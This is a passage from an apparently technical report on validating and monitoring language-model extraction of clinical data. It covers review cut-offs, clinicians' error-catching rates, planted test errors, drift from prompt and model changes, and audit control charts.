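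Developers have to choose the two cut-offs together. If they set the importance cut-off first and then add a coverage cut-off to shorten the list, the second removes some true omissions that the first had let through. With a 15% limit, this raised the share of omissions that the reviewer never saw to between 18.8% and 49.8%. The system instead tests pairs of cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most sentences, and stops at the first pair that fails. It then uses the passing pair that shows the fewest sentences. For 95% confidence it needs at least 19 labelled documents, because the probability of a perfect result on 18 by luck is 5.4% (0.85¹⁸), which is above the 5% allowed.

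The joint method met the 15% limit on all five sets of documents, but the amount of reading varied widely. It showed the reviewer 26% of the source sentences for chest X-ray reports and 29% for conversations between doctors and patients. For hospital stays, it showed 62% in one set and 66% in another, where the average was 236 sentences per patient. Reading that much may save the reviewer little work compared with reading the whole record. Even so, the method failed to show the reviewer at least one omission in most of the long documents.

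The limit also depends on who decides what counts as an omission. GPT-5 labelled the omissions used to set the cut-offs. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of the conversations, the system failed to show 6.7% of the omissions one clinician identified and 21.0% of those the other identified.

In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's help. Without help, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions from the summaries. With help, either the clinician or the system highlighted 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. But an automated comparison found that the clinicians' edits corrected a similar share of omissions with and without help, so showing a reviewer a missing sentence evidently doesn't ensure that it gets into the summary.

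### Learning from clinicians' corrections

The methods described so far need a set of checked fields before review begins. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, start without one and use the reviewers' corrections to decide what to review next. The researchers, who work for the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, needed to divide the treatment of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, into lines of therapy. A new line usually starts when doctors change the drugs because the cancer has returned, but whether a planned transplant or a restart after a pause counts depends on the study's definition. Abstractors had already turned the records into lists of treatments, so the model, GPT-5-mini, interpreted those lists instead of reading the notes.

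For each change of treatment, the model decides whether a new line begins. The method groups similar changes and estimates the probability that the model's decision is wrong:

(e + 4π) / (n + 4),

where n is the number of times clinicians have checked the same decision on the same kind of change, e is how often they overturned it, and π is a starting estimate based on how clinicians usually classify that kind of change. Suppose clinicians have reviewed ten cases in which doctors added a drug, and counted nine as new lines. The method estimates the chance of a new line as (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. If the model now says "same line", π is 0.83. If clinicians have overturned one of two earlier "same line" decisions, the probability of error is (1 + 3.33)/(2 + 4), or 0.72. For "new line", π is 0.17, and if clinicians have upheld all eight earlier decisions, the probability of error is only 0.06.

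The confidence for a patient is the probability that every decision in the patient's history is right, assuming independent errors. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence, the method updates its estimates, and the model receives the corrections as examples. Oni and colleagues simulated this with decisions that clinicians had already made, taking 100 random groups of 100 patients and reviewing seven patients per round. They measured how much review it took to bring residual error, the share of all patients with an uncorrected mistake, down to 5%:

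| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest model-stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence from past corrections first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (ideal) | 29.8% |

The model's stated confidence was a weak guide to which decisions needed review, because the model rated 96% of them at 8 or more out of 10. Its errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. For example, repeated treatments made up 6.2% of changes but 23.2% of errors, while switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes but only 5.4% of errors. The method learned this pattern from the corrections. All the review orders gave the model the same kind of feedback, so the method's advantage came from better choices of which patients to review.

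A residual error of 5% is less strict than a selective risk of 5%, because residual error divides the remaining errors by all patients, including those whose records clinicians have already corrected. When clinicians have reviewed 44.6% of patients, a residual error of 5% means errors in about 9% of the patients they haven't reviewed.

A real team also can't see the errors that remain, so it would have to use the method's own estimate of residual error to decide when to stop reviewing. That estimate typically fell to 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, by which time the true error was 2.1%. With the model's stated confidence, the estimate didn't reach 5% until they had reviewed 84%. The method would therefore still save a lot of review in practice, though this result comes from one dataset of 136 patients.

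When people review only doubtful cases, they learn little about the cases the system accepts. An error that the model repeats with high confidence can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely. Jin and colleagues note that banks must already check samples of processed items, including those approved automatically by software, and that these checks supply new labels for resetting the cut-off. A hospital can do the same by adding a random sample of accepted fields to the reviewers' queue without marking them.

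## How well human reviewers catch extraction errors

Sending a doubtful field to a person helps only if that person notices the error and corrects it. Official guidance tends to assume that this will happen. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes (software that drafts a note from a recorded consultation), found that the clearest point of agreement was that clinicians must check the text. One document requires them to confirm that the text is "true, accurate, and complete". In the few studies that counted corrections, reviewers corrected between about a quarter and four-fifths of the errors, depending largely on the kind of error.

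Human reviewers miss extraction errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. They can also miss an error because finding it means rereading a long record.

### Additions and abbreviations in an emergency department

The best evidence from real care comes from a trial at a paediatric emergency department, posted as a preprint in October 2026 and summarised by Yesil (2026) in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from the usual template or drafted by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing.

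The model had added 22 statements that the record didn't support, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only 6 (27%). If the errors were independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice a recorded symptom that the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it usually makes sense. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and a reader who sees either one written out has little reason to check the original. Extraction systems make the same kind of error when they turn shorthand into a code, as when "PCOS" in the invented note is coded as a single ovarian cyst.

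The doctors did best at catching invented statements, many of which software can also catch by searching for the supporting quotation. That search doesn't catch wrong expansions, so reviewers at a hospital that already runs it will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, perhaps closer to 6 in 22 than to 18 in 22.

None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that assessors rated as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The doctors also knew the patients, whereas the staff who code hospital letters in a general practice usually have only the letter.

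### Messages, mammograms and microscope images

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. On average, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and at least 13 of the 20 missed them in each draft. Only one physician dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

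Editing a reply is like checking extracted fields in that the reviewer starts from finished text that looks right. But a physician editing a reply has to divide attention among facts, advice and tone, while a field contains a single claim that the reviewer can look up. Four errors are also too few to represent the mistakes a model makes in practice, and harder or easier errors would have given a different miss rate.

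A larger comparison supports this. *One note in three* (2026) cites a preprint by Bergman and colleagues reporting that clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. However, the preprint comes from a vendor, and some of the extra findings may be false alarms.

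Research on automation bias in medicine has mostly used images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment didn't compare readings with and without AI, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those mammograms unaided.

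In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right unaided gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate.

The 7% counts only correct judgements that experts changed because of the AI. It leaves out errors they wouldn't have noticed anyway, so it doesn't show that reviewers catch 93% of errors. Someone checking extracted fields usually has no earlier judgement to change.

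Rosbach and colleagues also describe a measure of how far advice pulls an estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

An expert who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Researchers using a related statistical model found that the AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Averaging is often sensible for a continuous quantity, but it makes no sense for most extracted fields, because a letter either says that the patient takes metformin or doesn't. Image studies show that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but their percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to checking letters.

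### Reviewers correcting extracted values

*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reports the study closest to this task, done at Mount Sinai in New York. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each filled in a research database for 20 patients. For ten of them they searched the record themselves, and for the other ten they corrected values that a model had extracted, with the source notes beside each value. Accuracy was 68% by hand and 89% with the model, and the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

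These results support using the model, but they don't show how many of its errors the reviewers caught. The 89% accuracy with reviewers can't be compared directly with the model's own 69.3%, because Neuse and colleagues measured the reviewers on a different selection of variables that left out rare ones. The model's figure is an average over twelve variables, including three that scored zero because the model never returned a value for them. On the other nine, it averaged about 92%. The 89% could therefore reflect a lot of successful correction or very little.

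*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, a study of records from eye surgery, allows a rough estimate. It gives accuracy for the software alone and for people checking the software's output. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the net share of the software's errors that disappeared, assuming that the two methods covered the same charts:

| Type of task | By hand | Software alone | Person checking software | Errors removed |
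| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, such as dates of surgery | 88.67% | 96.48% | 98.90% | 69% |
| Advanced, such as complications after surgery | 78.92% | 92.62% | 95.60% | 40% |

Reviewers again did worse on errors that take more interpretation. When the software and the study's first human review disagreed about a complication, the software was right 78% of the time, which helps explain why reviewers defer to it. Reviewers who learn from experience to trust the software will usually be right, which makes it harder for them to stay alert to its mistakes.

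Reviewers can also make a good draft worse. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes reported by JUCM, an urgent-care journal, assessors rated AI drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, but 4.23 after physicians edited them. The edited notes were still more complete than notes written by hand (4.03). *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial in Kyoto in which editing improved the drafts. A model extracted facts from simulated eye-clinic records into templates, and the unedited drafts were of lower quality than the edited ones or those that doctors wrote themselves. The Kyoto drafts came from a small, fast model, which may have left the doctors more to improve.

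### From 500 errors to the final dataset

These rates matter most in combination with the rest of the process. Suppose a system extracts 10,000 fields, of which 500 are wrong. It accepts 8,000 automatically, with an error rate of 1%, and sends the other 2,000 to reviewers. The accepted fields contain 80 errors, so the reviewers' queue contains the other 420. If E is the total number of errors, a the number in accepted fields and d the share of queued errors that reviewers correct, then

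errors remaining = a + (E − a) × (1 − d).

| Share corrected by reviewers | Errors left in reviewed fields | Errors left in accepted fields | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 70% | 126 | 80 | 206 |
| One-third | 280 | 80 | 360 |
| None | 420 | 80 | 500 |

The 70% row is close to the catch rate that the eye-surgery study implies for basic fields, and the one-third row is the rate for the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study. If reviewers caught errors at the rate the emergency doctors corrected abbreviations, about 385 errors would remain.

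In this example, the fields that a person has checked are much less reliable than those accepted without review, because the system sends the fields most likely to be wrong to reviewers. If reviewers correct 70% of the errors, 6.3% of the reviewed fields are still wrong, compared with 1% of the accepted ones. If they correct one-third, 14% of the reviewed fields are still wrong. A label such as "verified by a clinician" would therefore mark the least reliable values.

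The example also shows that improving review is a better use of effort than improving the model. Raising the share of errors that reviewers catch from one-third to 70% removes 154 errors, while halving the error rate among accepted fields removes 40 and might take months of work on the model and its cut-offs.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never change a correct value to a wrong one. The queue contains 1,580 correct values, and if reviewers wrongly changed 1% of them, they would add about 16 errors.

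### Showing the source passage

Reviewers can check a value much more quickly if they can see where it came from. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, cancer researchers could click an extracted value to jump to its place in the note, and one said this "makes it easy to verify". Neuse and colleagues' screen similarly opens the full note and highlights the text the model used.

A highlight can also narrow a reviewer's attention too much. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes a review screen for the endometriosis reports mentioned earlier. One of the main worries in workshops was that users might feel falsely reassured when they saw that a critical field had supporting text, and skim it. Highlighting the whole sentence, including the word "Father" in the invented note, reduces this risk.

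To catch some errors, a reviewer needs more context than a single sentence. One of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants takes the date of a cancer diagnosis from the pathology specimen and never from a doctor's note, which is "not always accurate". Another found two conflicting cancer stages in a single pathology report and would have used the one in the diagnostic section over the one in the clinical history. To make such choices, a reviewer needs to see all the conflicting values side by side, with the type and date of each source. If the software shows only the value it chose, the reviewer can confirm that the value is in the record without learning that a better source contradicts it.

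When a model misses a value, the review screen has no passage to highlight. Reviewers using Neuse and colleagues' system could not see the values the model had missed, and the researchers list this as a fault to fix. A screen could at least show every empty field with a search box and the notes most likely to contain the answer, but the reviewer would still have to read those notes.

### Reading before seeing the model's answer

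A reviewer who fills in a field before seeing the model's value can't be swayed by it. Software then compares the two answers, and the reviewer rechecks any field where they differ. Sánchez similarly recommends that clinicians form their own diagnostic hypotheses before consulting the AI, but presents this as a proposal that nobody has tested directly.

Checking extracted fields requires comparing the model's answers with a person's unaided reading of the notes. In Neuse and colleagues' study, people reading unaided were right only 68% of the time, mostly because they overlooked facts scattered across many notes, so replacing the model's answers with theirs could add errors. Comparing the two exposes every error except those where the person and the model give the same wrong answer.

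Reading by hand took 2.6 times as long as correcting the model's output at Mount Sinai, and resolving any disagreements would take more time. Few hospitals would have time to do this for every field queued for review. It is more realistic for the few fields where an error could do serious harm, such as drug allergies, and for a small random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how much reviewers miss when they see the model's answer first.

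### Time and queue length

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple way to think about the trade-off between speed and detection. Borrowing from the theory of search, Lijo assumes that the chance of finding an error that is present rises with checking time V as

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ is 5 minutes for a document, a reviewer needs about 2 minutes to have a one-third chance of finding an error, 6 minutes for 70% and 11.5 minutes for 90%. Each further improvement costs more than the last.

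By the same formula, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when the queue grows but the number of reviewers doesn't. Suppose they have enough time to catch 70% of the errors in the 2,000 escalated fields. If the queue doubles and they have half as long for each field, they catch only 45%. Of the original 420 errors, 230 would then remain uncorrected instead of 126. If they had to check all 10,000 fields in the same number of hours, they would catch about 21% of the 500 errors and leave 393, compared with 206 across all fields when they check only the escalated ones. Real reviewers won't follow the formula exactly, but requiring a person to check everything can leave more errors uncorrected if nobody adds staff.

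Experiments suggest that time pressure also makes reviewers rely more on AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts under time pressure abandoned correct judgements no more often than they did without it, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. *EndoExtract* gives reviewers fields in paced batches to limit fatigue, but its designers haven't yet measured whether this reduces errors.

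Managers may also overestimate how much time staff save by reviewing a draft instead of writing the document themselves. In Kyoto, editing a draft discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one, but editing a draft referral letter, which takes about three minutes to write by hand, took almost a minute longer. Neither difference was statistically significant. For a short document, reading a draft and checking it against the record can be as much work as writing the document.

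### Rare errors and expected error rates

In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the same is probably true of reviewers looking for wrong fields. Most tests of reviewers contain far more errors than routine work does. For example, half of the mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) came from women with cancer. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, ordinary reading found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women.

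Escalation partly solves this problem. In the worked example, 21% of the fields in the queue are wrong, which is similar to the rate in Biro and colleagues' study, where four of the 18 drafts contained errors. A reviewer who checked only accepted fields would see one error in every hundred, and might well stop checking carefully after the first few dozen. This is another reason to mix the random sample of accepted fields into the ordinary queue.

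Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may matter as much as the rate itself. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers. A model checked short company briefs that another model had drafted, each containing nine figures from official filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When given a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The result is not direct evidence about human reviewers, who don't weigh costs stated in a prompt. The model also behaved more crudely than Lijo's theory predicted, tending to check every figure or none.

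Weaker evidence suggests the same pattern in people. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents. On average, these users said they checked 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more reported checking less (correlation −0.31). Almost two-thirds had already come across an error that could have affected a patient. People may exaggerate how carefully they check, so the real figure could be lower. Even at 70%, a reviewer who caught 70% of the errors in the outputs they checked would catch about half of all errors.

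A hospital can avoid encouraging this by telling reviewers the error rate in their queue. In the worked example, the system is 95% accurate overall, but one in five fields in the queue is wrong. A reviewer told only the overall accuracy will expect one error in 20 fields.

### Planted test errors

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in their queue, much as airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. Suppose the hospital plants 50 wrong values among the 2,000 fields and reviewers correct 35 of them. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. If they also corrected 294 real errors, the queue probably contained about 294 / 0.7 = 420 real errors, so about 126 remain. The hospital could not have estimated either total from the number of corrections alone.

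The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Judging by the emergency trial, a hospital that planted only invented symptoms might measure a catch rate above 80% while its reviewers were missing most of the wrong abbreviations. The best test errors are real mistakes from earlier audits, planted in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Software must also restore the correct value before anything reaches the record, whether or not the reviewer notices the planted error.

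Without such a test, teams tend to rely on impressions. One participant in Sivaraman and colleagues' study checked five patients at a time, changed the instructions until the output looked right, and then ran the next 100. This is a good way to improve instructions, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they produce errors. Finding no errors in five patients is compatible with errors in up to 45% of patients, even before allowing for errors the participant overlooked.

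### The reviewer's expertise

Experience protects against wrong suggestions to varying degrees. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with the false marks on the screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group's figures come from only 30 readings. But in the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

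Checking fields may require a different kind of expertise from the kind these studies measured. A consultant can tell that a drug is implausible for a patient but may not know whether the schema counts a stopped drug as "absent" or "not documented". A trained abstractor knows the schema but may not notice that the drug is implausible. Staff who process letters in general practices, some of them receptionists, may have neither clinical nor abstraction training. They can probably confirm a date or a blood pressure reading as well as anyone, but fields that need interpretation, such as whether angina is a diagnosis or only a suspicion, should go to someone with clinical knowledge.

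General training about AI doesn't seem to be enough to keep reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Skill may also fade with disuse. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the drop. If it does reflect lost skill, abstractors who only correct a model's output could gradually become worse at reading records, and regular practice filling in blank fields would be a simple precaution.

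### Making sure corrections are saved

Reviewers can notice an error without correcting it. In the *CARE* trial, clinicians' edits lowered the omission rate by only about 12 percentage points, even when the system had flagged missing sentences. The three clinicians also co-wrote the study, so they probably tried harder than most users would.

A correction can also be lost before it reaches the record, as in the London case. Software that requires someone to confirm each escalated field should keep unconfirmed fields in the queue, so that an interruption halfway through a letter doesn't add a false value or drop a true one. A button that approves the whole letter at once removes this protection.

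The software should also store the model's original value, the final value and the time the reviewer spent on it. Yesil recommends comparing unedited output with the final record, because counting edits misses errors that nobody edited. In the emergency trial, doctors had edited most of the drafts, and 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviations were still there when they signed.

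## Detecting drift after deployment

A validation describes one model, with one set of instructions, reading documents from one period. Drift is a later change in documents, patients, coding practice or the model that alters the system's error rate. Different changes undo different parts of the validation:

| Change | What no longer holds |
| --- | --- |
| New note template | recall, and how often "not documented" is right |
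| AI-written notes in the record | the assumption that a clinician composed each statement |
| Different patients | average accuracy and precision |
| Revised coding rules | the reference standard |
| New scanner | accuracy of the text conversion, and scores that use image quality |
| Edited prompt | accuracy of every field, including those the edit wasn't meant to affect |
| Updated or replaced model | accuracy, calibration and review cut-offs |

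### Changes in documents, patients and rules

A new template can change what clinicians write down even if their patients stay the same. *The effect of electronic health record software design on resident documentation* compared trainee eye doctors' notes in two record systems. After the switch, the share of notes that recorded smoking fell from 99% to 79%, while the share that recorded contact lens wear rose from 10% to 56%. An extraction system reading the new notes should therefore return "not documented" for smoking in about 21% of them, up from about 1%. Templates also change where information appears. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* cites a study of two Mayo Clinic sites where differences in note structure between record systems significantly affected how well language software transferred.

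Many clinicians now sign notes that software has drafted from a recording of the consultation. One large practice group produced more than 2.5 million such notes in a year, according to *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*. In one study cited by *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, 70% of drafts contained at least one error. Clinicians correct some of these errors before signing, and the rest enter the record as ordinary text.

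Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how often a model repeats an unsupported diagnosis that another model has added to a patient's record. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before the era of language models and had a model add to each one a possible diagnosis that the record didn't support. A second model, asked to summarise the hospital stay, repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis almost always still described it as possible, and standard quality scores showed no detectable change. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged only 14 of the additions to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely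 to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in care.

An extraction system might repeat such a diagnosis more often than a summary does, because the schema may have a field for it. As with copied-forward text, comparing the output with the note would not reveal the error, so a reviewer would have to check the recording or ask the clinician who was there.

A change in the mix of patients can raise the error rate even if the model's accuracy on each kind of patient stays the same. Suppose a system gets 1% of fields wrong for patients under 75 and 4% wrong for older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 1.6% to 2.5%. Real differences between groups can be larger. *GS-BrainText* (2026) found that one extraction system's F1 on Scottish brain scan reports ranged from 86.1% to 98.1% between health boards and from 77.6% to 91.7% between age groups.

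A model's performance doesn't always drift when the reports it reads change. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, trained small models on neck scan reports from 2017 and tested them on 7,503 reports from the next five years. Patients' ages, the share with fractures, report length and vocabulary all changed, but the F1 of one model with 4 billion parameters averaged 0.893 across 90-day periods, with a standard deviation of 0.055. Some of that variation must be chance, because fractures of any one bone were rare. Only 71 reports described a fracture of the third vertebra, three or four per period, so a real fall in recall for that bone could easily have gone unnoticed.

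A revised coding rule can change the correct answer even though the document stays the same. In the invented note, "taking metformin now" is coded "absent" because the patient has stopped taking it. If a hospital decides to reserve "absent" for drugs the patient never took, that output becomes wrong. The old reference standard becomes wrong too, so a test against it would still count the output as correct.

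I found no measurements of how a new document scanner affects extraction.

A blurrier image can make one digit look like another, and it also shifts any confidence score that uses image quality. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which covers software that reads microscope slides, calls for an impact assessment after any scanner change. The same precaution makes sense for scanned letters.

### Changes in prompts and models

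Editing a prompt to fix one field can make another less accurate. *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports results for four versions of a prompt for lung cancer staging. The second version raised accuracy on the extent of the main tumour from 18.7% to 48.9%, but accuracy on distant spread fell from 56.2% to 51.0%. A developer who tested only the tumour field would have missed this drop. Later versions improved both fields.

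Model updates can have the same effect without anyone at the hospital touching the system. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, gave GPT-4 the same transcripts from one Chinese hospital on three dates. The model answered five questions about each patient, such as whether the patient had died or gone into hospital:

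| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall agreement with human answers | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement had recovered by April 2025, but the share of true "yes" answers that the model missed had risen from 3.9% to 8.3%, while false "yes" answers had become much rarer. In a trial, tracking only agreement would not have revealed the risk of undercounting.

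Newer models show the same mix of gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 general test questions, 50 times each. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average but was reliably worse on 8.3% of the items. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same under marking that allowed small formatting differences. Constrained decoding would prevent some of those formatting failures. Xu and Wu also chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, so a typical extraction field would probably change less.

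Developers can pin a version by requesting a model with an identifier that the provider promises not to reassign. This prevents most unexpected changes, but not all. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a Claude model with a fixed identifier that reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs later. One measure of its bias halved, while another stayed the same. Faults in the provider's systems can also change the output, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model named in compliance documents may therefore differ from the one in use.

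Pinning also ends when the provider withdraws the model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public software projects that used retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of replacements came after the shutdown date, and only 4.5% of the developers' notes on the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression test. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, while OpenAI promises six months for its main models but as little as two weeks for previews. At half an hour per record, two full-time abstractors would need about eleven weeks to read the 1,825 records in the earlier sample-size example. A hospital that starts this work only when the notice arrives may not finish before the shutdown.

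A replacement model also needs new review cut-offs. In Gurram's study of receipts, the system could accept more of Claude Sonnet 5's answers under the stricter guarantees when it used separate cut-offs according to how well the document supported each value. Separate cut-offs gave no such advantage with other models on the same receipts.

### Signals that need no correct answers

A hospital can track several figures every day that are good at exposing gross failures, without anyone checking individual fields. In one project that Kim examined, the code that handled errors from a retired model identified every dog as a golden retriever. Similar code in a clinical system might turn every failed request into "not documented", and a count of empty fields would reveal that within hours. Subtler drift can leave all of these figures unchanged.

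The share of empty fields stays level if a model starts to invent values as often as it misses them. Suppose 50 of 100 fields should be empty. A model that fills in five of those and leaves blank five that should be filled still returns 50 empty fields, with ten errors. The share can also jump when the model has made no mistakes, as the smoking example shows.

Software can also compare the distribution of values with an earlier period. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) illustrates this for diagnosis codes with the population stability index (PSI):

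PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ / aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share of values in category i during the earlier period and bᵢ is the share now. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. If the share of patients marked as having diabetes rose from 8% to 12%, the index would be only 0.018. The share would have to reach about 18.5% to trigger an alert. The index also misses errors that cancel out. If a model wrongly adds diabetes to 200 records and misses it in 200 others, the total is the same and the index is zero.

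The number of rule failures can fall as a model gets worse. On the invented note, if a model extracts "2021" but marks metformin as current, its output contains a contradiction that a rule catches. If a model misses "until 2021", it leaves the year blank, and the rule no longer has a contradiction to catch.

Disagreement between two models stays low when both make the same new mistake, such as misreading a new template. The second model can drift too, so upgrading it could make disagreement rise or fall even if the extraction model stayed the same. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, the upgrade from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 had a regression rate of 22.6%, meaning that the newer version misjudged many items that the older one had judged correctly.

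The escalation rate doesn't change if a model is as confident in its new errors as it was in its old correct answers. The override rate, which counts reviewers' corrections, depends on the reviewers as well as the model. In the earlier worked example, reviewers corrected 70% of 420 errors, or 294. If the errors in the queue doubled to 840 and tired reviewers caught 35%, they would again make 294 corrections.

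### Auditing accepted fields

Measuring the error rate requires knowing the correct values for some fields. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for statistical tests that need few such values, but its framework doesn't yet cover language models. The simplest alternative is a random audit. Each week, software randomly selects 200 fields that the system accepted automatically, including fields marked "not documented". An abstractor fills in each field from the document without seeing the model's value, and a second person settles any mismatch.

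A control chart helps staff tell a real change from ordinary variation. It plots the number of errors each week against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the normal average. With a normal error rate of 2%, the average is 4 errors in 200 fields and the limit is

4 + 3 × √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 9.9,

so 10 errors trigger an alarm. The table shows how the chart performs at different true error rates. The last column assumes that the system accepts 8,000 fields a week and counts the errors above the normal 2%, up to and including the week of the alarm.

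| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average weeks to an alarm | Extra wrong values by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (normal) | 0.7% | 134 (false alarm) | none |
| 3% | 8% | 12 | 990 |
| 4% | 28% | 3.6 | 570 |
| 5% | 55% | 1.8 | 440 |

A rise in the error rate to 5% triggers an alarm in roughly half of weeks, so detection takes about two weeks on average. A rise to 3% adds fewer errors each week but more than twice as many in total, because it takes much longer to detect. Auditing more fields each week would help most with these small increases.

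The hospital also has to establish that 2% is normal. Forty errors in the first 2,000 audited fields would give an estimate of 2%, but the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 2.7%. Errors cluster within documents, so how fields are sampled also matters. If errors clustered as much as in Gurram's receipts, the limit would be about 12.4 instead of 9.9, and the chart would take longer to detect a rise. Drawing one field from each of 200 letters avoids the problem, but staff then have to open 200 letters.

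Rare fields are much harder to monitor. If a schema has 50 equally common fields, the audit checks only about four values of each per week. If half the values for one field became wrong after a template change, the overall error rate would rise only to about 3%, and the main chart would take around three months to detect the change. A separate quarterly chart for that field would have 52 values and a limit of 5 errors. It would detect a jump to 50% in the first quarter, but would take about two years on average to detect a rise from 2% to 5%.

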